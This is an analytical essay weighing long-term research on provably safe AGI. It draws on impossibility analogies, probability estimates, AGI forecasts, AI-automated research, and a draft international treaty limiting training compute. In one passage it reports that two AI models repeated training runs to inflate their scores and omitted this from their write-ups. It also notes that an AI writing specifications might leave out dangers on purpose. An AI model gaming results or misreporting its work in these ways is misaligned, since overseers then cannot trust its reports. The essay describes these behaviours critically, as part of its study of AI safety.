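Yudkowsky is more cautious in the essays than their titles suggest. He writes that "learning when to lose hope is an important skill", and that anyone who attempts such a problem should keep in mind the reasons they can't succeed. He declines to say how likely anyone is to build a Friendly AI, because any number would be "wildly unstable". He argues against giving up early, but doesn't claim that success is likely.

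They also suggest studying the problem for "a year or five" to see whether it comes to seem less impossible. Yudkowsky and his colleagues studied it for much longer. MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their research, and Yudkowsky now thinks it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good. This is one group's experience, but it is more relevant to AGI than the Wright brothers' is.

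### Long efforts that could not succeed

In *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023), Remmelt Ellen starts from this change of mind, quoting Yudkowsky's hopeful words from 2008 beside a 2022 statement that researchers were not on course to solve the problem in time. Ellen then lists problems that capable people worked on for decades or longer before someone showed them to be unsolvable.

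Perpetual motion is the most familiar example of a problem that turned out to be impossible. Inventors were designing perpetual motion machines in the Middle Ages, and in 1494 Leonardo da Vinci told them to take their place with the alchemists. The physical law that rules these machines out, the conservation of energy, was not established until the nineteenth century.

The mathematician David Hilbert's programme is a closer parallel, because it too aimed at proof. Hilbert wanted to put mathematics on a formal foundation that was consistent, could settle every statement, and came with a mechanical method for doing so. In September 1930 he declared: "We must know. We will know!" Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem the day before, in the same city. The theorem showed that no consistent set of axioms of the kind Hilbert wanted can settle every statement, even about whole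 numbers.

In another example, from engineering, designers wanted databases spread over many computers that would always answer, always give the latest information, and keep working if the network split in two. No design can do all three. If a customer withdraws money on one side of the split, a computer on the other side must either refuse to state the balance or risk giving the old one.

Ellen points out that flight, Moon rockets and perpetual motion all belonged to the same class of problems before anyone knew which were possible. The post therefore proposes spending a few million dollars to find out whether controlling AGI is impossible, as a hedge against the tens of millions already spent looking for a solution. Researchers would define "control", "AGI" and "safe" exactly and try to derive a contradiction. This is a good idea even if the attempt will probably fail, because the exact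 definitions would still be useful.

The post also argues that AGI cannot stay safe in the long run. The conditions that suit machine parts would kill people. Making silicon chips, for example, takes temperatures above 1,400 °C. Components that happen to change their surroundings in ways that produce more such components will become more common, whatever goals their designers gave them. These changes will eventually make Earth unlivable for people. Ellen credits the reasoning to Forrest Landry, a systems theorist.

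In the comments on *The Control Problem*, a critic replied that these arguments show at best "practical unsolvability". The critic argued that a superintelligence might resist an incentive indefinitely, just as most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many generations despite the obvious temptation. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be so, but relying on practical unsolvability weakens the comparison with perpetual motion, which a tested law of physics forbids. The post contains no formal proof that safe AGI is impossible.

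### Three uses of "impossible"

Yudkowsky distinguishes problems that have been proved impossible from problems that people see no way to solve. The second category should be divided, because a problem that nobody has examined closely differs from one that experts have examined and doubt can be solved. People call something impossible when nobody knows how to do it, when experts doubt that anyone can, or when a proof or a well-tested physical law rules it out.

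| Goal | What "impossible" meant early on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Experts doubted it | Achieved in 1903 |
| Nuclear energy | Nobody knew how, and experts doubted it | Achieved in 1942 |
| Perpetual motion | Nobody knew how | A physical law forbids it |
| Hilbert's foundation for mathematics | Nobody knew how | Theorems from the 1930s forbid it |
| Dividing any angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass | Experts doubted it | A proof from 1837 forbids it |

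Experts were wrong to doubt that flight was possible, but right to doubt that the angle problem could be solved. William Gasarch discusses the angle problem in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For a long time people knew that the construction was impossible, although they had no proof and no idea what one would look like. The only goals in the table that have not been achieved are those that a law of nature or a theorem turned out to rule out, and early on nobody could have been certain which ones those were.

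Where provable safety for AGI belongs depends on what "provably safe" means:

- **Certain to do no harm in the real world.** This is forbidden. A proof about a physical machine always rests on assumptions about the world, so more decades of work would not help.
- **Proved safe under stated assumptions.** For a trivial specification this is possible already. For a useful AGI, with a specification that covers serious harm, nobody knows how to do it and many experts doubt that anyone can. The theorems about computation forbid a verifier that judges every program correctly, but not a proof about one well-chosen design.
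- **Proved to have only a small chance of violating its specification.** Again nobody knows how, and the doubts are mostly about the world model. No theorem forbids such a bound in general, though Knightian uncertainty may rule out a defensible one for some tasks.

The analogy with flight is therefore relevant only to the more modest senses of "provably safe", not to absolute certainty.

Experts with the same evidence can disagree widely, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubt deserves. One example is the question of whether P equals NP, or roughly whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams put the probability that P equals NP at 20%. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity (2018), considered this "nearly 20% too high".

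Some computer scientists would treat a strong shared belief as more than doubt. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) tended to agree with Scott Aaronson's remark that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature. That belief still stands, but several similar ones were overturned in 2026.

### Limits of computation that fell in 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices, such as "A is yes, or B is yes, or C is no". Solving it means determining whether any set of choices meets every condition. Trying every set takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

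In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method whose exponent grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). The ratio of this exponent to *n* shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly, so the method beats 2ᶜⁿ for any fixed *c* > 0 once *n* is large enough.

That month Anthropic's AI also helped to overturn experts' belief that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers needs about *n*² steps. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992. Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed in such limits, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reasons were that many people had failed to find faster methods, and that it was his opinion. He wished for a deeper theoretical reason but doubted one could exist. The conservation of energy has much better support, since physicists have tested it in an enormous range of processes.

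Multiplication has surprised experts repeatedly. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged a Moscow seminar to prove that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, as the school method does. *Multiplication Hits the Speed Limit*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved that fewer steps are enough.

The school method of multiplying 23 by 45 uses four small products: 2 × 4, 2 × 5, 3 × 4 and 3 × 5. Karatsuba's method needs only three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. Subtracting 8 and 15 from 45 leaves 22, which is the sum of the two missing products. The answer is 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. Repeating this on the parts of long *n*-digit numbers reduces the work to about *n*^1.58 steps.

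In 2019, Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* presented a method that reached the speed two mathematicians had predicted in 1971. Van der Hoeven said at the time, "We feel that the story for integer multiplication ends here." In October 2026, OpenAI published a slightly faster method and a slightly faster Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies.

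These results show that a long, unsuccessful search by people is weaker evidence of a limit than many experts assumed. AI can now search the same ground and sometimes finds what people missed. This gives some support for not ruling out a proof of AGI safety merely because people have failed to find one.

The practical gains are tiny, however. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Other contributors have since improved the multiplication method, but the improved formula saves only about 0.02% even for numbers with 10²⁴ bits, before overhead. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released on 6 October, though he expects some of the ideas to become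 useful. A safety proof would be useless if it worked only for computers too large to build.

Other limits turned out to be real. Many experts doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately, but OpenAI's AI proved it in October. OpenAI also reduced the exponent in the number of steps needed for matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Within two months, it proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can do better. Gasarch had never considered that someone might prove this. An AI looking for a proof that AGI can be safe might likewise prove that it can't.

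All of these problems had exact statements, so everyone could agree on what would count as a solution. Researchers do not yet have an exact statement of the problem for safe AGI. Solving another problem thought impossible could also hurt the attempt, if it broke the cryptography that some of the designs rely on.

### How much the record should count

The examples people remember are a biased sample. Suppose experts doubted 100 goals, of which people later achieved 10. If historians and journalists retell 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, the public will hear about nine of each and may conclude that such goals have an even chance of success.

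OpenAI's results are unusual because the number of attempts is public. The company tried about 4,000 open mathematical problems and reported full or partial results on 372 groups of them. Someone who read only about the successes would get a much more favorable impression of what the model could do.

Even a fair sample would not help much. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian method, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Flight, nuclear energy and the Moon landing make three successes in three attempts, which gives 4/5. Adding the failures of perpetual motion, Hilbert's programme and the angle problem gives 4/8, or one half, which is also the rule's estimate when there are no past attempts to count.

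The result also depends on which examples count as similar. Open Philanthropy used the same rule to estimate when AGI might arrive. Its central estimate was about an 8% chance by the end of 2036, but other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%. It said that choosing the comparison classes takes "highly subjective judgments".

History should have even less influence on someone who has studied the proposed designs. If that person gives provable AGI safety, meaning a small and defensible bound on risk, a 10% chance of being achievable, the odds are 1 to 9. Bayes's rule multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the goal is achievable than if it is not. The Wright brothers would have flown in either case, so their success is relevant only because the problems loosely resemble each other. Even a generous factor of 1.2 would raise the estimate only to about 12%. Hilbert's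 failure, given equal weight in the other direction, would bring it back to 10%.

Evidence about the problem itself could move the estimate much further. Suppose researchers proved that a capable AI agent would avoid some serious harm throughout long tasks in a realistic setting, and determined critics could not break the specification or the world model. If this were ten times more likely in a world where the goal is achievable than in one where it is not, the estimate would rise from 10% to about 53%. The factor of ten is invented, but nuclear physics offers a real example of such evidence. In 1939 experimenters found that splitting a uranium atom releases more than one neutron on average, which was far better evidence about whether a chain reaction was possible than any story about Lord Kelvin.

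A proof that safe AGI is impossible under realistic assumptions would reduce the estimate almost to zero. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that such a proof might show, for example, that no AI can rewrite itself many times while keeping a knowably stable way of making decisions and a low total risk of failure. Less decisive evidence would also lower the estimate, such as finding that proofs about neural networks become hopelessly long as the networks grow, or that critics keep finding flaws in every specification.

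Most of the successes came after failures that people could learn from. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before one killed him in 1896, and the Wright brothers studied his results. People might not be able to learn from a failed AGI in the same way. Tennyson Bardwell's student report for Aaronson's AI alignment course summarised Yudkowsky's argument that a failed attempt "might not leave room for another try".

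Researchers can fail to find a proof as often as the pioneers of flight failed to fly, because a proof checker can reject a million bad proofs without hurting anyone. The danger comes when developers switch on an AGI whose proof is valid but relies on a mistaken specification or world model. They can look for such mistakes in weaker systems first, but those systems may never reach the situations where the mistakes matter.

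## What justifies decades of work before success is possible?

Someone who thinks that provable safety for AGI is probably unachievable can still favour decades of work on it, if a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth more than the work costs. One way to judge this is to multiply four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeed:

1. The problem is solvable, meaning that a small and defensible bound on the risk is possible.
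2. Researchers solve it before somebody builds an AGI without a proof.
3. Developers everywhere adopt the solution.
4. Adopting it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have killed everyone.

Nobody knows these probabilities, but suppose for illustration that they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.003, so with a world population of 8 billion, the work would save 24 million lives in expectation. That figure averages a 99.7% chance that the work prevents nothing and a 0.3% chance that it saves everyone alive. At $100 million a year for forty years, the work would cost about $170 per expected life saved.

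That estimate is too high if other people would do some of the work anyway. If companies and universities already had a 0.25 chance of solving the problem in time, the programme would add only 0.05 to the second factor, and the total would fall to 4 million lives.

Halving any factor halves the result, so the most important factor is the one people disagree about most. This is probably the second, because it depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI late in the century might put it at 0.6, which gives 48 million lives. Someone who expects AGI within two years might put it at 0.001, which gives 80,000. People also disagree about whether the problem is solvable. Research can help settle that, but research on proofs does little to change when AGI arrives.

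The fourth factor is easy to overestimate because it is the chance that unproven AGI kills everyone multiplied by the chance that proofs would prevent this. Someone who puts these at 20% and 50% should use 0.1. The other half of the disasters might come from a wrong specification, which a proof does not detect.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

An argument of this kind can seem to justify anything. Suppose a stranger promises to save 10²⁴ people in another universe if you hand over your wallet, and you think there is one chance in 10¹⁸ that the stranger can do it. Handing over the wallet would save a million lives in expectation, but it would be foolish. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

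The usual reply is that 0.003 is not a tiny probability. Tossing eight heads in a row is only slightly more likely, and people take precautions against much less likely disasters. This reply depends on the four guesses being roughly right. If each were ten times smaller, the product would be 3 in 10 million, and the programme would save an expected 2,400 lives at about $1.7 million each.

People who agree that safe AI is unlikely can still disagree widely about how unlikely it is. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt describes a debate with Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy thought research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to maybe 2%. Hunt thought an increase from 1 in a trillion to 2 in a trillion was more likely. Both increases double the chance, but if the alternative is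 that everyone dies, Yampolskiy's would save 80 million lives in expectation and Hunt's would save less than a hundredth of one life.

Neither gave a calculation. Hunt's figure seems far too confident for an informal argument, especially after a year in which AI overturned several mathematical beliefs that experts had held on better evidence. Anyone who gave Hunt's argument even a 1% chance of being wrong, and used Yampolskiy's figures in that case, would again get a figure of 800,000 lives.

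A more serious limitation is that the stakes don't favour proofs in particular, because saving 8 billion lives is also a reason to do any other work that might prevent the same catastrophe. The calculation may show that people should do something about the risk from AGI, but the choice between proofs and other methods depends on how likely each is to help and how much it costs.

### Research that extra people cannot hurry

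One reason to start early is that some research has to happen in order. Löb's theorem of 1955 built on Gödel's work from 1931, and MIRI's researchers applied it to self-modifying AI in 2013. A large budget in 1931 would not have let all this work happen at once, because the later questions depended on the earlier results. Similarly, someone has to write a safety specification before critics can find a flaw in it, and critics have to find the flaw before the writers can repair it.

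Suppose that a small group would need forty years to make an AGI provably safe, and that ten of those years go to steps that must be done in order. More people can share the other thirty years of work. With ten times as many researchers, the project takes 10 + 3 = 13 years. With a hundred times as many, it takes 10.3 years. Adding people can never bring the total below ten years, so a government that waited until AGI was five years away would be too late however much it spent.

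AI may weaken this argument, because it can speed up the steps. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI may now be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring more people, however many. If AI made every step of research on provable safety ten times faster, ten years of sequential work would take one year.

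Some steps would be hard to speed up with AI. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, and having an AI take part in a public debate cannot make it run ten times faster. A world model of how a drug affects people over twenty years may also need twenty years of observations. The case for starting early is strongest for this kind of work and weakest for proofs, which AI already produces quickly.

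### Partial results and keeping the option open

A programme that never makes an AGI provably safe might still produce useful technology. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of secure software, verified sensors, remote kill switches and devices that work only in certain places. They think all of these may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not, and would provide benefits "in their own right".

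They also expect the upfront costs to be spread over many systems. Suppose thorough testing costs $10 million for each new AI, while a specification and world model cost $100 million once and each AI then costs $1 million to verify. For eleven AIs, testing is slightly cheaper, at $110 million against $111 million, but for twelve or more, verification is cheaper, so developers have less reason to cut corners. These figures are invented, and the saving depends on the same specification suiting every new AI. That is plausible for a DNA synthesis machine with a fixed list of forbidden sequences, but not for an AGI that keeps finding new things to do.

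Partial results are also a weaker reason for a long programme when they can be obtained without it. If the benefit is a safer water supply, a funder could pay for verified water-system software directly, without pursuing AGI. Companies are already verifying software, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did in 2026. Secure software therefore counts in favour of a long programme mainly where nobody else would produce it, for example because the work helps everyone a little but doesn't help any one customer enough for them to pay for it.

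An early start also keeps success possible if AGI arrives later than people expected. If it takes ten years to train researchers and build their tools, and AGI arrives in fifteen, an established field could spend all fifteen years on the problem, but a new one would have only five left.

A funder could keep this option open without committing to forty years of funding, by paying for five years and continuing only if the results were encouraging. At $100 million a year, the first stage would cost $500 million. If it had a one in five chance of showing that the rest was hopeless, the option to stop would save $700 million on average, more than the cost of the stage. The stage would need to produce evidence that could change the funder's mind, such as whether determined critics can break a proposed specification.

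### AGI may arrive first

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

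Multiplying these medians gives a rough chance that research would finish before AGI arrives:

| Research finishes in | Chance that AGI has already arrived | Chance that research finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 40% | 60% |
| 2065 | 60% | 40% |

On these forecasts, even a solution that took nearly forty years would have a reasonable chance of arriving in time. The figure of 0.3 in the opening example would fit a problem that took slightly longer to solve.

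However, the panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a model reached 3.1 hours. An AI might also be dangerous without meeting the panel's definition, since it could design a virus without being good at accounting or cheap to run.

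Other forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no major deliberate slowdown in development. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They infer that AI itself is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

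That evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks also have clear answers, unlike most office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

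Forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that several of the forecasters behind the short estimates moved their dates later during 2025, and that in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slowed it down, their dates could be wrong even if they judged the technology correctly.

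A long programme can be justified without confidence that AGI is far away. If someone gives equal weight to the median expert and to a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive within five years, the chance that a solution in 2065 comes first falls from 40% to 20%. Replacing 0.3 with 0.2 in the original calculation reduces the total from 24 million lives to 16 million. With 95% of the weight on the short forecast, the chance is 2% and the total is 1.6 million. Most of the programme's value comes from scenarios in which AGI arrives late, so it falls in proportion to their probability. Near-certainty that AGI is a few years away would defeat the argument, but the published evidence does not support that level of confidence.

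### Whether to let AI do the research later

Suppose the research would take twenty years at today's speed, and AI will make all of it ten times faster five years from now. A team that starts today will have fifteen years of work left at that point, which it will do in a year and a half, finishing six and a half years from now. A team that waits for the speed-up will do all twenty years of work in two and finish seven years from now, so the first team's five years of early work gain only six months.

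The result changes if AI can speed up only half of the work. Suppose that the first ten of the twenty years go into specifications and world models, which AI cannot speed up, and the last ten go into proofs, which AI can make ten times faster. The early team finishes in 10 + 1 = 11 years and the team that waits finishes in 5 + 10 + 1 = 16, so starting early gains the full five years. The objection therefore depends on which parts of the research AI will be able to speed up.

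In autumn 2026, AI was not ready to take on research as a whole. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training AI. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

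Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, even though their recorded reasoning included the fact that this would inflate the result. One write-up contained little about the repeats and the other omitted them. People had to check everything, which removed much of the benefit of using AI. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the score may soon be out of date. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still did not match it.

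A proof checker would have caught this sort of exaggeration in a proof, so the formal part of the research is unusually safe to hand over to AI. It is also becoming cheap. Resolution, an alignment theory nonprofit, had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of a major geometry theorem that its researchers need to study how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that this took about a week and an estimated $135,000, and produced some 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents followed a 112-page plan that a researcher had developed with AI and based closely on published proofs.

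AI also does well at safety research when there is a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each system proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour, and used the scores on public tests to improve the method. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. The AI systems' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

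But somebody had already decided how to measure those faults. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announces the same study, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but not yet in open-ended research. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt explains that conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment should mean, is harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress. He argues that if AI will soon run experiments cheaply, people should give more priority to specifying what the experiments ought to measure.

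It therefore makes sense to wait for AI to do most of the proofs, but much of the work of writing specifications should not wait. An AI that writes specifications might leave out a danger by mistake or on purpose, and no proof checker would detect the omission. People could rely on the AI's judgement only if they already had good reason to trust it, and the research is meant to provide that reason.

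### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

Money spent on theory can't fund empirical safety research, which tests and corrects the models people use. A method that makes current models less deceptive could help within months, while a theorem about an AGI that nobody has designed may never help. This is a good objection to funding theory if an extra dollar reduces the risk more when spent on empirical work.

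The value of extra funding depends partly on how much each field already receives. Suppose empirical research receives $1 billion a year and research on proofs $100 million, and each doubling of either budget reduces the risk by a fixed amount. Another $100 million would double the budget for proofs but raise the empirical budget by only 10%, or about a seventh of a doubling. The money should then go to proofs unless doubling the empirical budget does more than seven times as much good as doubling the budget for proofs. Nobody has measured that ratio, and the calculation assumes there are enough good researchers to hire, so it shows only that the better-known field is not automatically the better investment.

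AI may also change the comparison. If automated researchers can already reduce well-measured faults better than experienced people can, extra funding for people to do the same work may achieve less than it used to. Work that AI cannot yet do, including some empirical work, then becomes relatively more valuable. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of judging whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

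Dalrymple and colleagues want funders to support a portfolio of approaches rather than one field, because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. The portfolio would start with cheap tests and add stronger guarantees later, so that it offers the best available protection at any time. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for combining theory with experience, although bridge engineers, like the pioneers of flight, could learn from their failures.

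### False confidence and faster AI

Hunt objects that safety research makes the danger worse. Hunt argues that any solution will be "only probabilistic, not airtight", and that a superintelligence will exploit the smallest hole. Meanwhile, the research lets companies keep building more powerful AI in the belief that someone will solve the problem in time. Hunt therefore wants a global pause on frontier development.

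The demand for an airtight solution is too strong, as is Yampolskiy's claim that there is no partial safety. The point about false confidence is better, and it applies especially to proofs. "Provably safe" sounds like a promise of certainty, but a company could use the phrase for an AGI whose proof covers only memory errors. A government might also allow dangerous development to continue because a well-funded programme seemed likely to produce a proof.

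A small increase in risk from false confidence would cancel the benefit. In the original example, the programme reduces the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. If false confidence raised that chance by the same amount, the programme would save nobody in expectation, and any larger increase would make it harmful.

The research could also speed up AI development directly. An AI that is better at proving theorems is probably better at writing code, and a detailed world model could help an AI plan an attack as well as help a verifier prevent one. Cotton-Barratt calls automating conceptual research "somewhat fraught" for a similar reason, though he thinks it is probably good overall.

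The size of these effects is uncertain, but a modest programme on specifications probably adds little to the pace of AI. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to build more powerful models and better provers, and they went ahead without MIRI's theorems. The danger would grow if the programme became famous or companies paid for it. Researchers could reduce it by following Keles's advice to name the property they have proved, and by saying publicly that unfinished research is no reason to go ahead with an AGI.

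### How the plan depends on the time left

Decades of work make sense if there is a fair chance that AGI is at least twenty years away, either because it is difficult or because people delay it. Some important steps must also need doing before AI can do them. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2029, or if a trustworthy AI could soon do all the research in a month, there would be little reason to plan for 2060.

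Because nobody knows how much time is left, it is better to arrange the work so that each stage is useful even if it turns out to be the last:

| Time until AGI | Work to put first | What it might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | Verified software for AI laboratories and critical infrastructure, and better measures of success for automated safety research | Fewer easy ways for an AI to escape or do harm |
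| 5 to 20 years | Specifications and world models for narrow, dangerous fields, with critics paid to break them | Guarantees for machines such as DNA synthesisers |
| More than 20 years | General theory of specifications, world models and AI that changes itself | Possibly a defensible bound on the risk from an AGI |

If only a few years remain, a proof of a whole AGI's safety should no longer be the main goal. Most of the money should go to work that could be ready in time, including empirical research, and AI should do as much of the proving as possible. People would focus on deciding what to prove and checking that the theorems mean what they intended. Lifland and colleagues go further and think pausing or slowing frontier development is urgent, because they expect automated AI researchers in 2027 and think companies are not on track to align them.

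Even then, it would be worth paying a small group to keep working on the general theory. The forecasts could be wrong, or governments could slow AI development, and the group could then use the extra time from the first day.

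## Could a global agreement not to build AGI take the place of the research?

If every country agreed not to build AGI and kept its word forever, nobody would need a proof that AGI is safe. Advocates of a long attempt at provable safety doubt that the world can count on such an agreement. Governments might never sign one, and if they did, they would have to enforce it for decades against anyone who expected to gain by breaking it.

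### Defining what the agreement bans

A ban needs a test that an inspector can apply. The usual definition of AGI would be a poor test, because a developer could evade it by leaving out a few cognitive tasks or describing the system as a set of specialised tools.

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That describes what the treaty should prevent, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets the definition. Scher and colleagues also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that they still need to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

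They would prefer to limit AI by its abilities, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a system will be able to do. They would therefore limit computation, making any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic) illegal. Inspectors can measure computation fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and experts disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a strict limit on training, and the highest, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest.

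### How fast a computing limit loses its force

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

Suppose the least capable system that a treaty has to prevent would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. (Nobody knows the real number.) If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be 10²⁷/*r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. If *r* is 10, the requirement reaches MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, and a developer could then train the system without exceeding the limit. After five years it reaches 10²² FLOP, below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, can do that much computation in about a week.

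| Yearly reduction in the computation needed | Years until a run within the legal limit is enough | Years until an unmonitored run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 17 |
| 10 times | 3 | 5 |
| 50 times | 1.8 | 2.9 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even faster rate, at which the legal limit would fail in about 20 months.

The treaty's governing body could keep lowering the limit, but if the compute required fell tenfold each year, it would reach 10²⁰ FLOP after seven years. A single H100 can do that much computation in 28 hours, so inspectors would have to watch individual computers.

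These rates come from a world in which companies spend billions of dollars on improving AI, and progress would probably be slower under a ban. Epoch AI also notes that some innovations help more at larger scales. In one comparison, replacing an older kind of network with a transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. If nobody could train large models, part of the usual progress might stop. However, someone violating the ban could train a small model on the outputs of an existing large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was trained on, with 3% of the computation.

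A limit on computation can therefore last for decades only if governments also restrict research on algorithms. Such research is much harder to police, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and some ordinary computers.

### Why a country might cheat

An agreement also has to cover every country that could build AGI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

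A country in the agreement could restart development in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers that both pause, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which would give the leader time to find out and respond. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months.

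When the leader has less time to respond, it has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation ends in month 19, when monitoring starts to cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 32, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than cooperation lasts in any of these cases.

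Gan's numbers rest on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, so they are not a forecast. The mechanism is more convincing, because any pause that lets the stock of chips grow makes a secret restart faster. Governments could slow this effect by banning the production of new AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered such a ban but decided against it because the chips also have harmless uses.

### MIRI's proposed treaty

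The draft treaty is the strongest reply to these objections because it proposes a specific rule to address each one. It is meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might quickly lead to superintelligence.

- **Training.** Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.
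- **Chips.** Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors, cameras and power meters check what the chips are doing. If inspectors cannot tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
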